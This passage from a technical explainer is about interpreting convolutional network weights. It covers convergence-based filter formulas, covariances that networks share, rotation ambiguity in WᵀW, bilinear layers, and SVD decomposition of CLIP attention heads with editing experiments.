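*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts from the training objective instead of an observed regularity. Suppose that training minimises the loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When training has converged, the pull of the data on every weight exactly cancels the pull of the penalty. For a convolutional layer, this means

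$$W=-\frac1\lambda\sum_{\text{patches }x} g\,x^{\mathsf T}$$

The sum runs over all patches of all training images. For each patch, g lists how much the loss would rise if each filter's response to it rose slightly. Every filter is therefore a weighted sum of training patches. A patch's weight is positive if a stronger response to it would lower the loss, and negative if it would raise the loss.

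This gives some theoretical support to the idea of a filter as a template, because the filter is a sum of the patches it should respond to, minus those it should not. But the sum covers millions of patches and need not resemble any one of them. In deeper layers the patches consist of channel activations, so interpreting the filter still requires knowing what each input channel represents. The equation is exact only at convergence, and most training runs stop earlier.

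Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives an expression for WᵀW that follows from the objective without an ansatz. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* also uses the conditions for convergence to show why the ansatz usually holds, and it suggests that its own formula may be more accurate than the ansatz once training has converged.

### Covariances that networks share

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually have different filters. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) asked whether the networks' weight covariances still agree. We can't compare the covariances directly beyond the first layer, because channel 17 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 17 in the other.

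To get around this, they ran both networks on the same images and found the rotation A (reflections allowed) that brings the first network's channel activations as close as possible to the second's. If the first network's activations φ become Aφ in the second, a filter w in the first network's next layer corresponds to Aw in the second, since (Aw)·(Aφ) = w·φ. They compared the weight covariances after this alignment, so the comparison depends on activations to match the channels.

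Most of the experiments used scattering networks, in which the spatial filters are fixed wavelets (small wave-like patterns) and training sets only the weights that mix channels. In those with three hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the aligned covariances agreed more closely in wider networks. Almost all the useful information lay in a small part of the space. In a 128-channel layer, about 30 directions were enough to preserve accuracy, and different training runs found the same ones.

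#### Replacing every filter with a random one

Guth and colleagues then generated new networks from the covariances alone. One layer at a time, they replaced every filter with a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance, and realigned each layer with the one before. The widest of these networks reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 89% after they retrained the final classifier, compared with 92% for the trained original. The 89% looks less remarkable given that a method without learned features reached 90% in other research, although most such methods stay below 83%.

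This may work because, in snapshots taken during training, the filters kept their random starting values almost unchanged, except that training amplified them along a few shared directions. Individual filters in these networks are therefore close to random samples, and trying to name each one would be a mistake. Guth and colleagues conclude that the learned information is in the covariance.

The conclusion holds only for some networks. On ImageNet, scattering networks of practical width didn't fit the Gaussian model. Guth and colleagues point out that channels in ImageNet networks sometimes specialise in recognisable things, as in the case studies of InceptionV1. They also note that a single Gaussian can't reproduce the oriented filters of an ordinary first layer.

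*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* extends the comparison to networks trained on different images. It uses versions of VGG with frozen spatial kernels, so the only convolutional weights to compare are those that mix channels. After alignment, the main directions of these weights were similar between networks trained on different sets of natural images well beyond the first few layers, though less similar than the spatial patterns. Part of the learned channel mixing is therefore common to photographs in general, which fits the earlier finding that a ResNet-50 could reuse channels from man-made objects to classify natural ones.

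### What a rotation hides

The feature ansatz and the shared covariances both describe WᵀW, and many different sets of filters have the same WᵀW. If R is any rotation of the output channels, then

$$(RW)^{\mathsf T}(RW)=W^{\mathsf T}R^{\mathsf T}R\,W=W^{\mathsf T}W$$

The singular values and the patch directions v stay the same as well, and only the output patterns u change. For instance, rotating the two filters of the example by 45 degrees gives

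$$RW=\begin{pmatrix}2.83&0.71&-1.41\\-1.41&0.71&2.83\end{pmatrix}$$

The original layer has one filter for a left-to-right difference and one for brightness. The rotated layer has two mirror-image filters, one for patches that are bright on the left and one for patches that are bright on the right. With no biases, the outputs after ReLU are:

| Patch | Original filters | Rotated filters |
|---|---|---|
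| (1, 0, 0) | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 and 3 | 2.12 and 2.12 |

The two layers compute different things because of the ReLU. Without it, the next layer could undo the rotation, making them equivalent. For example, the original layer responds to the patch (0, 0, 1) only with a weak brightness signal, whereas the rotated layer has a channel dedicated to that patch. WᵀW alone shows that both layers are sensitive to brightness and left-right differences, but not which patterns their channels detect.

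Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that WᵀW determines the filters only up to rotation and reflection. The same limit applies to their pictures of edge detection. The brightness of each point is the length of Wx for the patch x at that point, and this length is the same for the original and the rotated filters. It is also √10 for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the picture marks these two opposite edges identically.

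A full SVD records the rotation in the patterns u, but listing only the directions v and their singular values leaves it out. How much this omission matters depends on whether individual channels mean anything in the network. In the wide scattering networks on CIFAR-10, almost any rotation works equally well if the next layer is adjusted to it. For ordinary image classifiers, Praggastis and colleagues cite a study by Bau and colleagues in which directions close to single channels were easier to interpret than randomly rotated ones.

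### Layers that can be decomposed exactly

One way to avoid the problem is to change the activation function. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. Each output channel has two filters, w and z, and multiplies their responses:

$$(w\cdot x)(z\cdot x)=x^{\mathsf T}Bx,\qquad B=\tfrac12\big(wz^{\mathsf T}+zw^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

Because B is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors q with eigenvalues μ, and the output equals

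$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

for every possible patch. No step of this calculation is an approximation, and it needs no data. Each channel has its own matrix B, so a rotation of the channels can't go unnoticed. Doubling w and halving z leaves B unchanged, which also removes the arbitrary balance between the two filters.

With w = (3, 0, −3) and z = (1, 1, 1), the non-zero eigenvalues are 3.67 and −3.67, with eigenvectors of about (0.91, 0.41, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.41, 0.91). The channel therefore squares the patch's match with a pattern that is bright on the left and subtracts its squared match with the mirror image. For the patch (1, 0, 0), this gives 3.67 × (0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 3, which is the product of the two filter responses, 3 and 1.

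The same algebra applies to convolutional layers, with x as a patch across all input channels. For 64 channels and 3×3 kernels, B is a 576×576 matrix. One limit of this approach is that squaring removes the sign of a match, so without biases the channel responds identically to a patch and its negative. Another is that two bilinear layers in a row multiply four responses together, which a single matrix can't describe. The most important limit is that existing ReLU classifiers don't have this form, so researchers have to train a new network or replace the activation functions in an old one, which may change what it has learned.

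#### Learning the parts from data

Another option is to keep the network as it is and look for a better way to split its weights. Gentile and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun et al.) and stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq et al.), and describe both as data-dependent.

The rotated example shows why data could help. SVD splits its matrix into a difference part and a brightness part, but one could also split it into its two rows, and both sets of parts add up to the same weights. The weight matrix alone is not enough to choose between them. On the patch (1, 0, 0), however, only the first row's channel is active after ReLU, and on (0, 0, 1) only the second row's, so the split by rows describes the layer more simply for these patches. The drawback of using data is that the parts may then depend on which images the researcher chose.

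#### The data-free decomposition of CLIP

Gentile and colleagues use plain SVD on a part of the network where the rotation problem doesn't arise. In a transformer, an attention head collects information from different image patches and passes it on through two matrices in a row, with no activation function between them, so the individual channels in between have no special status. It is therefore natural to study the product of the two matrices, whose singular vectors describe what the head reads and writes.

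CLIP places images and text in a common space, so these directions can also be named with text. Gentile and colleagues describe each output direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights, choosing phrases that fit the direction and are related to each other. For one direction in the last layer, the phrases were "pink red", "red telephone" and other phrases about red. For another direction, in the layer before, the phrases were about winter.

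They tested these descriptions by editing the network. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds on water and water birds on land, which misleads a classifier that relies on the background. Setting the singular values of background directions to 0 raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the group of images where it did worst. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.0%. The 2022 framework for convolutional layers lacks this kind of test. Other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, and an attempt to suppress unsafe content barely changed the results for unsafe text queries (29.3% to 29.5%).

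The procedure doesn't transfer directly to ordinary convolutional classifiers. These networks usually have a ReLU between layers and have no text space for looking up a direction, so naming one would again require images. The closest counterpart is a pointwise layer that adds its output to a residual sum without an activation function, as in ConvNeXt. SVD could at least identify what such a layer adds to the sum, since no ReLU interferes.
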